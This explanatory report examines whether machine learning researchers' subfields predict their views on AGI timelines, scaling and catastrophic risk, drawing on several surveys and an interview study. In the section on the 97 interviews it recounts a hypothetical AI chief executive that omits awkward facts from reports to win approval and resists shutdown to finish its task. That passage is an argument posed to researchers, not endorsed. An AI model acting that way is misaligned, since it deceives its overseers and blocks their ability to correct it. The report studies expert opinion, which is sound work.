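# Research subfield as a predictor of machine learning researchers' views on AGI and catastrophic risk

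## What would it mean for a subfield to predict a researcher's views?

Machine learning is the part of computer science that studies systems that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Almost all of today's artificial intelligence comes from it. Its researchers share much of their mathematics and engineering but disagree widely about where the work is heading. Some expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level ability, within a few years. Others think it is centuries away or will never come. Researchers also disagree about the separate question of whether AGI could cause a catastrophe.

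Views vary widely even among researchers who publish at the same venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Asked to suppose that machines will one day outdo people at every task, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. One in ten put the chance at 25% or more.

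Researchers' daily work may help explain their views on AGI and catastrophic risk. People who train language models see different successes and failures from people who train robots to handle objects, and the two groups have different teachers, textbooks and conferences. If these differences affect what researchers believe, then knowing someone's subfield, the branch of machine learning they work in, should help an outsider predict their views. How much it helps depends on how the outsider assigns people to subfields, which belief is at issue, and what "predict" means.

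### Five subfields

| Subfield | What it studies | A typical problem | Main specialist conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing (NLP) | Systems that process or produce human language | Translate a rental contract from Finnish into English | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL |
| Computer vision | Systems that interpret images and video | Mark every pedestrian in a street photograph | CVPR, ICCV, ECCV |
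| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Training a system by rewarding the results of its actions | Learn to play a video game from the score alone | Reinforcement Learning Conference (since 2024) |
| Learning theory | The mathematics of when and why learning from data works | Prove how many examples a learner needs before its error on new data falls below 1% | COLT, ALT |
| Robotics | Machines that sense and act in the physical world | Pick up an unfamiliar mug without breaking it | ICRA, IROS, RSS, CoRL |

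Researchers from all five subfields also publish at the large general conferences, mainly NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Reinforcement learning researchers relied on these for years before founding a sizeable conference of their own.

Many people belong to more than one subfield. A student who teaches a robot arm to stack blocks by trial and error, using only camera images, is doing robotics, reinforcement learning and computer vision at once. Companies train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, so many language researchers now use its methods every day. Specialisms within each field overlap too. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) let language researchers select every NLP specialism that fitted their last three years of work, and the shares who chose each of the five most popular added up to 151%.

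### Four beliefs that come apart

When people say someone "believes in AGI", they usually conflate four claims: that AGI will arrive at all, that it will arrive by some date, that scaling will be enough to produce it, and that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Scaling means improving models by using established methods with more computing power, more data and larger networks.

A hypothetical computer vision researcher, Ilse, builds systems that read medical scans. She thinks AGI will come, because a machine could in principle do anything a brain does, but she doubts it will come before 2090. She rejects the idea that scaling is enough, because her models start making mistakes whenever a hospital buys a new scanner, however many old scans she adds to the training data. She also finds a catastrophe this century quite plausible, with or without AGI, because she expects armies and power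 companies to hand decisions to systems that fail in the same way. Her experience with the scanners explains both her doubts about scaling and her worry about catastrophe, but an acquaintance who had heard only the doubts would probably guess that she was relaxed about risk.

Real experts can also sound worried on one question and unworried on another. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, whether they agreed with a series of short statements. Only 27% agreed that existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, unless many people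 skipped one. These two views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but they mean that researchers can't simply be divided into the worried and the unworried.

Researchers have been most sceptical of the claim that scaling, or adding computing power and data to current models, will lead to AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, polled 475 AI researchers for a 2025 report. TechSpot reported that 76% thought scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Someone who holds that view can still expect AGI soon through some new method.

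Views on whether AGI will come are harder to separate from views on when, because survey designers tend to ask only for the date. Grace and colleagues asked when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would be feasible, defining it as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some respondents typed "never" instead of a number of years, and the team recorded this as 100 million years. For questions about harm, the team told everyone to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, so a respondent who expects it in 2300 could still report a high chance of disaster.

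The four beliefs do support one another. Anyone who thinks scaling is enough, and that investors will keep paying for it, has little reason to doubt that AGI will arrive. Field also found that people who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system. These are tendencies across a sample, though, and Ilse would not fit them.

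### Three meanings of "predict"

Suppose that 60% of reinforcement learning researchers and 40% of vision researchers agree with some statement about AGI (these figures are invented). Subfield then predicts opinion in the sense that the group averages differ, here by 20 percentage points. Newspaper summaries of surveys nearly always use "predicts" in this sense.

Improving guesses about individuals is a stricter test. In a room with equal numbers from the two fields, someone who guesses each person's answer without knowing their field will be right half the time. Someone who knows the field, and guesses "agree" for every reinforcement learning researcher and "disagree" for every vision researcher, will be right 60% of the time but still wrong about four people in ten.

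The strongest interpretation is that working in a subfield changes what people believe. A gap between averages cannot establish this, because people may choose a field based on what they already think. AI safety research is the clearest case. Field's survey asked for agreement, on a five-point scale, with the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, and safety researchers in the sample averaged 1.57 while academics averaged 3.27. Some of that gap may come from what safety researchers learn on the job, but a good part surely comes from worried people going into safety. Grace and colleagues raised the same difficulty about respondents who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it, but they may have thought about it so much because they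 were already concerned.

The gap can also come from differences in where researchers studied. In the same survey, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A subfield that recruited heavily from Asian universities would therefore show an early average date, regardless of what its members worked on. Following the same people as they changed subfields would test causation much better than a single survey can.

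### Variance explained

Statisticians have a standard measure that links the gap between groups to the guess about an individual. Variance explained is the share of all the differences in opinion that lies between groups and not within them:

**variance explained = between-group variance ÷ total variance**

Total variance is the average squared distance between each person's answer and the overall average. Between-group variance is the same calculation with each person's answer replaced by the average for their field. Between-group variance divided by total variance would be 100% if everyone within each field agreed and the fields differed, and zero if all fields had the same average.

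In the invented example, agreement is scored as 1 and disagreement as 0. The overall average is 0.5 and every answer lies 0.5 away from it, so the total variance is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. The two group averages, 0.6 and 0.4, each lie 0.1 from the overall average, so the between-group variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. That is 4% of the total, so 96% of the variance is within the two fields, even with a 20-point gap between them.

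Real surveys give ratios of this order. Michael and colleagues asked language researchers whether private firms have too much influence on their field, and 82% of those in academia agreed, against 58% of those in industry. Working in industry had a correlation of −0.25 with agreeing, the strongest they found between any demographic trait and any opinion. With two groups, squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, here about 6%. (They also use "variance explained" for how much of the variation across all their questions a single cluster of beliefs captures, which doesn't measure differences between groups.) Field's averages for safety researchers, academics and industry staff imply, on a rough calculation, that profession explains a little under a fifth of the variance in views on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Most of that comes from the safety researchers,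 who made up about a tenth of the sample and had mostly come through one fellowship programme.

A large difference between a small group and everyone else barely raises the measure. If 90% of a field agreed with a statement and only 50% of everyone else did, but the field held one researcher in twenty, subfield would explain just 3% of the variance. The measure also tends to be too high in small samples. If 100 people were sorted into five groups at random, the groups' averages would differ slightly by chance, and group membership would "explain" about 4% of the variance on average, as much as the real 20-point gap did.

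### Deciding who belongs where

Before anyone can compare subfields, they have to put people in them, and there are three usual ways.

The simplest way to identify a researcher's subfield is to ask, but the answer depends partly on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which area of AI they had worked in longest, whereas Michael and colleagues asked about the last three years and accepted several answers. A researcher who spent a decade on vision and moved to language models in 2021 would count as a vision researcher in the first survey and a language researcher in the second.

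An analyst can use publication records to assign researchers to subfields without asking them. The records show the conference where a paper appeared, or its category on arXiv, the site where most machine learning researchers post their papers before publication. ArXiv has separate categories for language, vision, robotics and machine learning in general. This method works for thousands of people at once, but it classifies papers, so a theorist who helps with one robotics paper gets a robotics label. The general categories and conferences also include work from every subfield, which leaves many authors with no useful label.

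The third way is to read the researcher's online profile, such as a personal website or the list of interests on Google Scholar. Profiles show how people want colleagues to see them, which may be close to the idea of an intellectual tradition, but they become outdated. The choice of method matters because, in 97 interviews from 2022, the fields that researchers named in conversation matched their online profiles rather poorly.

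Assigning researchers to the wrong subfield usually makes a real difference between subfields look smaller. In the invented example, if a fifth of the people in each group really belonged to the other, the measured gap would shrink from 20 points to 12, and the variance explained would fall from 4% to about 1.4%. So a weak result can mean that subfield hardly matters, or that too many researchers were assigned to the wrong one.

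### Three survey terms

A survey's sampling frame is the list from which the survey team draws the people it invites. Grace and colleagues built theirs from people who had published at six general AI venues, so they could not invite roboticists who published only at robotics conferences. The roboticists they did invite had some involvement in mainstream machine learning.

The response rate, the share of invited people who answer, was 15% in that survey and 10% in Field's. A low rate biases the results if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. It would distort a comparison between subfields if, for example, worried language researchers replied but worried vision researchers did not. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of such bias and found none large enough to affect the results much.

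A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, lists it among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. A 50% chance was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 years away under the second. The date for a 50% chance was 2047 when they asked about machines taking over all tasks, and 2116 when they asked about all occupations.

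In a survey that assigns question wordings at random, framing should affect every subfield about equally. In comparisons across surveys, differences in wording can be mistaken for differences between subfields. Michael and colleagues deliberately let respondents use whatever definition of AGI they preferred, while Field defined it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A roboticist might reasonably expect AI that meets Field's definition long before a machine that can fix a sink. Survey dates matter too. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, so comparing language researchers polled in one year with vision researchers polled in the next would mix the effect of subfield with the effect of year.

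## What did language researchers believe about scaling, AGI and catastrophe in 2022?

In May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, which asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) about 32 contested statements on their field. ChatGPT did not come out until that November, but researchers were already arguing about GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI had released in 2020. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former language researchers about the period. Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled thinking that GPT-3 would let him reproduce in a month what had taken a doctoral student five years. Others saw a product they couldn't inspect and a lot of hype, and several of the younger researchers remembered feeling that they had to pick a side. Julian Michael, the survey's first author, described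 NLP at the time as "already a field in crisis".

### How the survey worked

Michael and colleagues set out to survey active researchers, whom they defined as people who had co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society. By their count, 6,323 people qualified. They received 480 completed surveys but based all their published results on the 327 that came from this group, about 5% of those who qualified. That is a respectable number for this community. By comparison, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) had 155 usable responses from researchers in NLP and neighbouring disciplines for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*

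For each statement, respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. The team deliberately left out a neutral option and told people to choose a weak answer even if they barely leaned one way. "Agreed" therefore includes people who were almost undecided. For example, 30% agreed that NLP funding and jobs would fall by at least half within ten years, but only 7% chose plain "agree". People who could not choose could say that the question was ill-posed, that they didn't know enough or that they preferred not to answer. Fewer than 20% did so on any statement, and the percentages exclude them.

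After each block of statements, respondents also predicted what share of the target group would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. These predictions are why the project has "meta" in its name. The team counted each guess as the midpoint of its band and averaged the results. The team took the idea from the PhilPapers Surveys, in which philosophers reported both their own views and what they believed the profession's views were.

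The survey's results are a better guide to academics in the United States who follow NLP on Twitter than to the field as a whole. About 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, and about three-quarters used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, while people in Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Academics outnumbered industry researchers by more than three to one. Michael and colleagues did not reweight the answers to correct for these imbalances, partly because they had so few Asian respondents that weighting them more heavily would mostly have amplified noise.

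### Scaling and its rivals

Seven of the statements bear most directly on AGI, how it might come about and what it might do:

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up "established existing techniques", with whatever computing power and data this century could provide, will be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP" | 17% | 47% |
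| "Discrete general-purpose representations of language structure grounded in linguistic theory" will be necessary to solve some important NLP problems in practice | 50% | 38% |
| "Expert-designed strong inductive biases" will be necessary to solve some important NLP problems in practice | 51% | 37% |
| Understanding how AGI might develop, with its benefits and risks, "should be a significant priority for NLP researchers" | 58% | 56% |
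| "Recent developments in large-scale ML modeling", for instance in language modelling and reinforcement learning, "are significant steps toward the development of AGI" | 57% | 57% |
| This century, automation of work by AI "could plausibly lead to economic restructuring and societal changes" at least as great as those of the Industrial Revolution | 73% | 57% |
| It is "plausible" that a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war" could result this century from decisions made by AI or machine learning systems | 36% | 37% |

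The scaling statement had less support than any other in the survey, and respondents overestimated its popularity by 30 points, their largest error. Some of that error may be caution, because people who don't know what their colleagues think tend to guess near 50%. But caution can't explain why respondents thought more of their colleagues believed in scaling than in the need for linguistic structure, when believers in linguistic structure outnumbered believers in scaling by about three to one.

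The team used "linguistic structure" to mean explicit representations, such as a diagram of a sentence's grammar or a graph of who did what to whom. An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning system that favours some solutions over others. Every learning system has some, but the statement was about strong ones that an expert designs, such as a set of grammatical rules common to all human languages. Researchers in the field have long disagreed about whether language systems need explicit structure or strong biases of this kind.

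At least about a third of respondents must have rejected both the scaling statement and the claim that linguistic structure is necessary, since 83% rejected the first and only 50% accepted the second. Some of them probably expected new kinds of research question to matter more. When Michael and colleagues asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, the most popular answer, with 33%, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks. Only 12% had guessed that this would be the most popular answer.

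More respondents agreed that the field had its priorities wrong. Some 72% thought it focused too much on scaling, and 82% wanted it to draw more on disciplines such as cognitive science and sociolinguistics. 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from specific results in linguistics or cognitive science. This surprised the team, who pointed out that the most-cited systems at the time owed very little to either discipline.

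These are the views of people who publish at ACL venues, and many of the researchers then building the largest models did not publish there. Samuel Bowman, the survey's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that the people in industry who did much of the early work on scaling had never been closely involved with academic NLP, where researchers regarded them as outsiders. If the survey had covered everyone who worked on language models in 2022, more than 17% might have agreed with the scaling statement.

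### Seeing progress towards AGI without believing in scaling

Only 17% of respondents accepted the scaling statement, but 57% thought that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI. So at least roughly 40% held the view about AGI without accepting the scaling statement. These positions are compatible because the scaling statement is a much stronger claim than it looks.

A single exception is enough to make the statement false. For example, a researcher might expect scaled-up models to write superb English novels but doubt that anyone will ever collect enough data for them to translate well from a language with a few hundred elderly speakers and almost no written records. If she thinks that translating this language is an important problem, she should disagree with the statement.

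The statement also excludes new methods, so someone who expected AGI to come from very large models plus one or two inventions would have to disagree with it, even if they thought scaling was most of what was needed. When Michael and colleagues published the final version of their results in 2023, they pointed out that the best models combined scale with newer techniques. They gave the example of Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

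The statement about AGI is much weaker, since a step can be significant and still leave most of the distance to go. The team also left AGI undefined, because someone would have objected to any definition. Some of the 57% who agreed with the statement therefore probably meant very different things by it. One person may have been thinking of a program that passes university exams, and another of a machine that could raise a child.

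Respondents who thought AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers were twice as likely as those who did not to see recent models as significant steps towards it (74% versus 37%). Believing that AGI is approaching gives people a reason to study it, but people who already care about AGI may also be quicker to see signs of it. However, 23% of respondents thought AI could plausibly transform society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution but did not think AGI should be a priority, which suggests that ordinary automation was enough to worry or excite them.

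Popular summaries often lost these distinctions. *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by a member of the survey team, lists the 58% who wanted AGI to be a priority under the heading "NLP is on a path to AGI", which is a different claim. The Decoder's *Where AI researchers agree*, a news report on the results, described the 73% who thought upheaval was possible as seeing a potential problem for society. The survey statement did not specify whether the upheaval would be good or bad, and 87% of respondents expected NLP research to have a positive effect on the world in future.

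Respondents predicted the results on both AGI statements almost perfectly, and Michael and colleagues took this to mean that the community knows how divided it is. They may be right, but when the actual result is close to 50%, people who are guessing will also look well informed.

### Catastrophe

Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The statement drew many complaints. According to Michael and colleagues, some respondents thought nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and wrote that they would have agreed with a milder version. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, since people choose the training data, design the system and decide where to use it.

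Respondents also imagined quite different events. Some found the statement ridiculous because nobody would ever give an AI the "big red button". Others thought an AI with a minor role, such as supplying one of many warning signals, could start a war by making a mistake at a tense moment. The second group could think this without believing in AGI or in machines with their own goals, because they were worried about unreliable software, which is familiar to any language researcher.

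The word "plausible" was also ambiguous. A reader of *Survey of NLP Researchers* commented that some people might take it to mean a chance of 1% or more, and others only that they would accept the event in a film plot. The team member replied that early testers of the survey had pushed the wording towards whatever seemed most controversial. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome. A language researcher with that estimate could reasonably have called catastrophe plausible or implausible.

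Michael and colleagues concluded that 36% underestimated how many respondents were seriously concerned about harm from AI, because some balked at the comparison with nuclear war. But the vague word "plausible" also raised the figure, since it let people agree even if they thought the danger was remote. It isn't clear which effect was larger. The 36% is best treated as the share who would not dismiss the possibility, and is weak evidence of how likely they thought it was.

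Women (46%) and people who considered themselves members of an underrepresented minority in NLP (53%) agreed more often than other respondents. By a rough calculation, about 33% of respondents who weren't women agreed, as did about 30% of those who didn't report minority status. The two groups probably overlap, because women are a minority in NLP and respondents decided for themselves what counted as an underrepresented minority. Michael and colleagues suggested that these groups might be more pessimistic because technology has harmed them disproportionately in the past. They did not test this explanation, and it fits poorly for respondents who were picturing a nuclear accident, which would harm everybody.

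Respondents who expected NLP research to do good overall were also less likely to find catastrophe plausible (32%) than those who did not (60%).

### Can a language model understand language?

The widest regional split was over whether some model "trained only on text", given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Overall, 51% agreed that it could. Agreement was 61% among respondents living in the United States and 31% among those in Europe. Men were also more likely to agree than women (58% compared with 37%). Overall agreement rose to 67% when the model could learn from images and other sensory data as well as text.

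Although these researchers shared a subfield, those in the United States and those in Europe differed by 30 points, a gap too large to attribute to chance. With about 190 respondents in the United States and about 75 in Europe, random variation would rarely produce a gap of even 15 points. Recruitment could explain part of the difference if, for example, the Americans who followed the team on Twitter were unusually enthusiastic about language models.

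Even so, where researchers lived was a poor predictor of their views. Among the Americans and Europeans, region explains roughly 7% of the variance in answers. Nearly four in ten Americans held the view more common among Europeans, and three in ten Europeans held the view more common among Americans.

If respondents had come from each region in the same proportions as ACL members, overall agreement would have been nearer 46% than 51%. That estimate assumes that the few respondents from Asia and elsewhere were typical of their regions, which Michael and colleagues were unwilling to assume.

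### Which opinions went together

Michael and colleagues calculated correlations between every pair of statements. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of answers ranked respondents in the same order, −1 that they ranked them in opposite orders, and 0 that there was no such relationship. Statements on the same theme tended to have the strongest correlations. Among pairs from different blocks of the survey, the strongest correlation was 0.43, between the view that private firms have too much influence and the view that the field focuses too much on scale.

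The link between thinking that language models could understand language and thinking that recent models were significant steps towards AGI was almost as strong (0.42). People who thought models could understand language were also more likely to accept the scaling statement (0.30) and less likely to consider linguistic structure necessary (−0.38). The team described two loose positions. An "LM optimist" thinks that scaling could solve most problems in NLP and perhaps lead to AGI, while an "LM pessimist" wants more linguistics and cognitive science and less scaling.

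Demographic traits predicted researchers' opinions less well than their other opinions did. The strongest correlation between a demographic trait and an opinion was −0.25, between working in industry and thinking that private firms have too much influence. Living in the United States had a correlation of 0.22 with believing that a text-only model could understand language, and minority status had a correlation of 0.19 with finding catastrophe plausible. A demographic trait therefore explained at most 6% of the variance in an opinion, while the two strongest links between opinions each explained about 18%. In 2022, a language researcher's view on language understanding was a much better predictor of whether they saw progress towards AGI than their gender, country, seniority or employer. This may be partly because the two views are the same opinion in different words.

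The team also tried to find larger clusters of belief. They used principal component analysis, a method for finding combinations of answers that rise and fall together and ranking them by how much of the total variation each one captures. They fed in 101 features for each respondent, covering both opinions and demographic traits, and gave the four largest combinations informal names:

- *Scaling Maximalism* (11.7% of the variation) combined the belief that models can understand language with a lack of concern about carbon emissions or too much focus on scale.
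- *Concern about Fast Progress* (5.5%) combined the beliefs that AGI is a priority and that the field is moving towards it with a conviction that releasing easily misused systems is unethical.
- *Deep Learning Pessimism* (5.2%) combined doubts about the scientific value of NLP research with the view that catastrophe is plausible.
- *Jaded Empiricism* (4.0%) combined similar doubts with a long publication record and a relaxed attitude to predicting people's psychological traits.

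If the features had been unrelated and equally variable, each combination would have accounted for only about 1% of the variation, so the divide over scaling was real. But the team needed eight combinations to account for 41% of the variation, and they warned that sorting researchers into camps for and against scaling would hide a great deal of disagreement within each camp.

The view that catastrophe is plausible had one of its strongest associations with the third combination, along with the views that much of NLP is dubious science and that its future effects will not be good. Some language researchers evidently feared AI because they thought the work was poor. Others presumably feared it because they thought the work was succeeding, since agreement about catastrophe also correlated positively with both statements about AGI.

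Loyalty to a camp may explain some of the clustering. Michael and colleagues suggested treating the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior", because respondents could recognise a statement as the slogan of a group they liked or disliked. Liam Dugan, then a doctoral student, told Quanta Magazine that when he read the survey, he thought the side that believed scaling would lead to general intelligence was "completely crazy", and he brushed it off until ChatGPT came out. If many people reacted to the scaling statement in this way, the 17% partly measures how unpopular the scaling camp was. Michael and colleagues argued that the comparison between actual and predicted agreement should hold despite this problem, since respondents were predicting the same kind of answer they had just given.

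### Did research area matter?

The ten strongest demographic correlations that Michael and colleagues published involve employer, gender, country and minority status, not research area. The team published no test of whether specialists in grammar and machine translation held similar views, so the absence of research area from the list doesn't show that these specialists agreed.

Michael and colleagues collected data on respondents' specialisms. The list had 22 entries, and at least 20 people chose each one. The full chart of demographic correlations covers country, gender, minority status, employer, seniority, publications, conference attendance, Twitter use and how people heard about the survey, but not research area. Some of the 101 features in the component analysis may have been research areas, but Michael and colleagues did not list the features, and no area appears among the strongest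 associations of the four main components.

Comparing respondents by subfield would have been a good small-scale test of whether researchers' beliefs are associated with their daily work. About 38 respondents worked on syntax, 54 on linguistic theory and cognitive modelling, 43 on connecting language to vision and robotics, and 129 on machine learning methods for NLP. The first two groups were probably keener on linguistic structure than the machine learning group, and it would be useful to know whether they also saw less progress towards AGI.

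With 327 respondents, the team would count a correlation as statistically significant only if it exceeded about 0.11. For an evenly divided statement, that means a gap of about 12 percentage points between the 101 people working on interpretability (how models produce their answers) and everyone else, or about 23 points for the 20 people working on speech. The test would therefore have missed modest differences involving the smaller areas. Other differences would have been less clear because people could tick several areas.

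The survey was not designed to compare language researchers with other machine learning researchers, so nobody can tell from its results whether 17% is an unusually low level of faith in scaling or 36% an unusually high level of concern about catastrophe. In a 2025 poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, which is close to the 83% of language researchers who rejected the scaling statement. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the poll came nearly three years later and concerned AGI, whereas the earlier statement concerned practical problems in NLP.

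Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) later used some of the Metasurvey's methods in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. They collected 303 responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from researchers in NLP, machine learning, linguistics, cognitive science, neuroscience and other fields. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. They also asked which of ten criteria, such as reasoning and adaptability, respondents had in mind when they used the word "intelligence", and found no significant differences by main research area. However, fields such as philosophy and mathematics had so few respondents that the survey could easily have missed a real difference, and researchers who share a definition of intelligence can still disagree about when machines will meet it.

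## How did answers differ by subfield when 97 researchers were interviewed?

In February and March 2022, a few months before the NLP Community Metasurvey, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers from many subfields by video call. Gates asked them the same set of questions about AGI and its dangers, so their answers can be compared by subfield, which is not possible with the Metasurvey. Most interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Maheen Shermohammed later analysed the transcripts and broke down many of the answers by field.

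Reinforcement learning (RL) researchers were more receptive than language or computer vision researchers to one of the two arguments for AI risk that Gates presented. No language researcher expected AGI within 50 years, and vision researchers were more likely to think it would never come. But most of the groups had fewer than 20 people, so chance could have produced most of these differences.

### The sample

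Gates recruited 92 of the 97 researchers from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five through recommendations. The 92 were chosen at random, according to the project's website, *Interviews*, but Gates recalled that the response rate to the invitations was usually below 5%. Gates thought this had skewed the sample towards sociable people who had time to spare and liked discussing their work or wanted the payment. The invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI in general and did not mention AI safety, so researchers worried about AI had no special reason to accept.

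About 90% of the interviewees were men, and nearly 40% were doctoral students. In *Risks from Advanced AI June 2022*, a talk at Stanford, Gates (2022) pointed out that the interviews ended on 4 March, before several striking new systems appeared that spring. These included PaLM, a large language model, and Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. Russia also invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and some researchers mentioned the invasion when discussing risk.

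The five recommended researchers could have a disproportionate effect on the results. Gates remarked that they had thought far more than the others about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want). If three of them worked in RL and accepted the arguments, they alone would have lowered that group's rejection rate by about five percentage points.

### The questions

Gates asked whether and when people would build very general systems, such as an AI chief executive or an AI scientist, that could perhaps replace every current human job. Shermohammed called these systems "AGI" for short and admitted that the term was imprecise.

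Gates then asked for opinions on two arguments. One, the alignment argument, is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody knows how to turn wishes like these into a mathematical objective without leaving out something important.

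The instrumental incentives argument holds that such systems will also have reason to avoid being shut off or limited, which is dangerous too. In Gates's example, the AI chief executive notices that its plans fail whenever people shut it down. It gets human approval by submitting a one-page memo, so it leaves out the awkward facts. The AI resists being switched off because it can't finish its task if it isn't running, not because it has a built-in survival instinct.

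Researchers who disagreed with the alignment argument often said that engineers would solve the problem during normal development, or that testing would catch failures before release. Some pointed out that humans aren't aligned with one another either. The most common objections to the instrumental incentives argument were that nobody would design the objective that way and that humans or other AIs would monitor the system. Shermohammed counted these reasons for the whole sample and not by field. A breakdown by field might have shown whether researchers were drawing on experience with their own systems.

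Rejecting both arguments didn't always mean being relaxed about AI. Seventeen people said that misuse by humans was the bigger problem.

### Two ways of labelling a field

Shermohammed compared fields using two sets of labels. One came from the interviews, in which Gates asked researchers to describe their area of AI in a few sentences. The other came from researchers' personal websites and the interests they list on Google Scholar. A researcher could have several labels in either set.

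A researcher's subfield can be hard to label from a few sentences of conversation. Gates published one of the interviews, *Interview with David Duvenaud*, under the researcher's own name. When asked about his area, Duvenaud described a web page that had impressed him, a book that converted him to a particular theory of probability, and a reluctant move into deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), before describing his current research, which he thought would lead to better simulations of things like the weather. A tagger could reasonably have put him under statistical inference, deep learning or applications. Even a perfect label would reveal little about his views on AGI, because he said that he would not be working in this area if he were trying his hardest to build AGI, and that he had chosen it partly because it was fun and needed no giant engineering effort.

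The two sets of labels often differed. Among people who answered the question on instrumental incentives, 10 counted as deep learning researchers by interview and 25 by profile. Deep learning researchers were among the groups most sceptical of the alignment argument when labelled by interview (55% rejected it) and among the least sceptical when labelled by profile (35%). The share of theorists who rejected it rose from 44% by interview to 56% by profile.

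Shermohammed trusted the profile labels more because the information was more regular and the tagger had more experience by then. Rejection rates for the two arguments were also somewhat more closely correlated across fields with the profile labels (0.55) than with the interview labels (0.43). That difference means very little with only about a dozen fields, but the other two reasons for preferring the profile labels seem sound.

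### How each subfield responded to the two arguments

The table uses the profile labels. "Rejected" means that the person answered the question but never called the argument valid.

| Subfield | Rejected the alignment argument | Rejected the instrumental incentives argument | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 57% | 47% | 19 |
| NLP | 58% | 45% | 11 |
| Learning theory (labelled "math or theory") | 56% | 44% | 16 |
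| Robotics | 38% | 50% | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 30% | 42% | 19 |
| Everyone who answered | 42% | 40% | 91 |

The group sizes are for the question on instrumental incentives. Slightly more people answered the one on alignment.

RL researchers rejected the alignment argument about half as often as researchers in vision, language or theory. The gap with vision and language changes little with how researchers are assigned to subfields. When the interviews are used to assign them, 62% of vision researchers, 57% of language researchers and 31% of RL researchers rejected the argument. The similar result makes the gap somewhat more credible, although many of the same people must be in both versions of each group.

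The share of researchers who rejected the instrumental incentives argument, that a system pursuing rewards would resist being switched off, varied by only eight percentage points across the five subfields. RL researchers answered much like vision researchers (8 of 19 rejected the argument, compared with 9 of 19), although training systems to pursue rewards might have given them firmer views than others. The share was highest among roboticists, at 50%, but that was four of eight people.

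More than 80% of the language researchers who answered both questions rejected at least one of the arguments, though they did not all reject the same one. Among academics in the whole sample, the figure was 56%.

The lowest rejection rates were outside these five subfields. In safety-related areas such as privacy, robustness and fairness, 18% of people rejected the alignment argument, as did 12% of the roughly nine people in inference. The rate in safety-related areas may again be low partly because worried people go into safety.

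### The gap between vision and reinforcement learning

Computer vision and RL were the largest of the five groups, so the gap between them on the alignment argument is the best one to examine. Shermohammed published percentages rather than counts, but the percentages are consistent with 12 of 21 vision researchers and 6 of 20 RL researchers rejecting the argument. The calculations below use these reconstructed counts.

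The gap is 57.1% minus 30.0%, or about 27 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to another, comes from the spread of answers within each group and the size of the group:

**standard error = √(0.571 × 0.429 ÷ 21 + 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.149, or 14.9 points**

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to +56 points, which is 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured value. If someone repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. The interviews are therefore compatible with vision researchers being far more sceptical than RL researchers, and just about compatible with no difference. A study would need around 50 people in each group, instead of 20, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 27 points.

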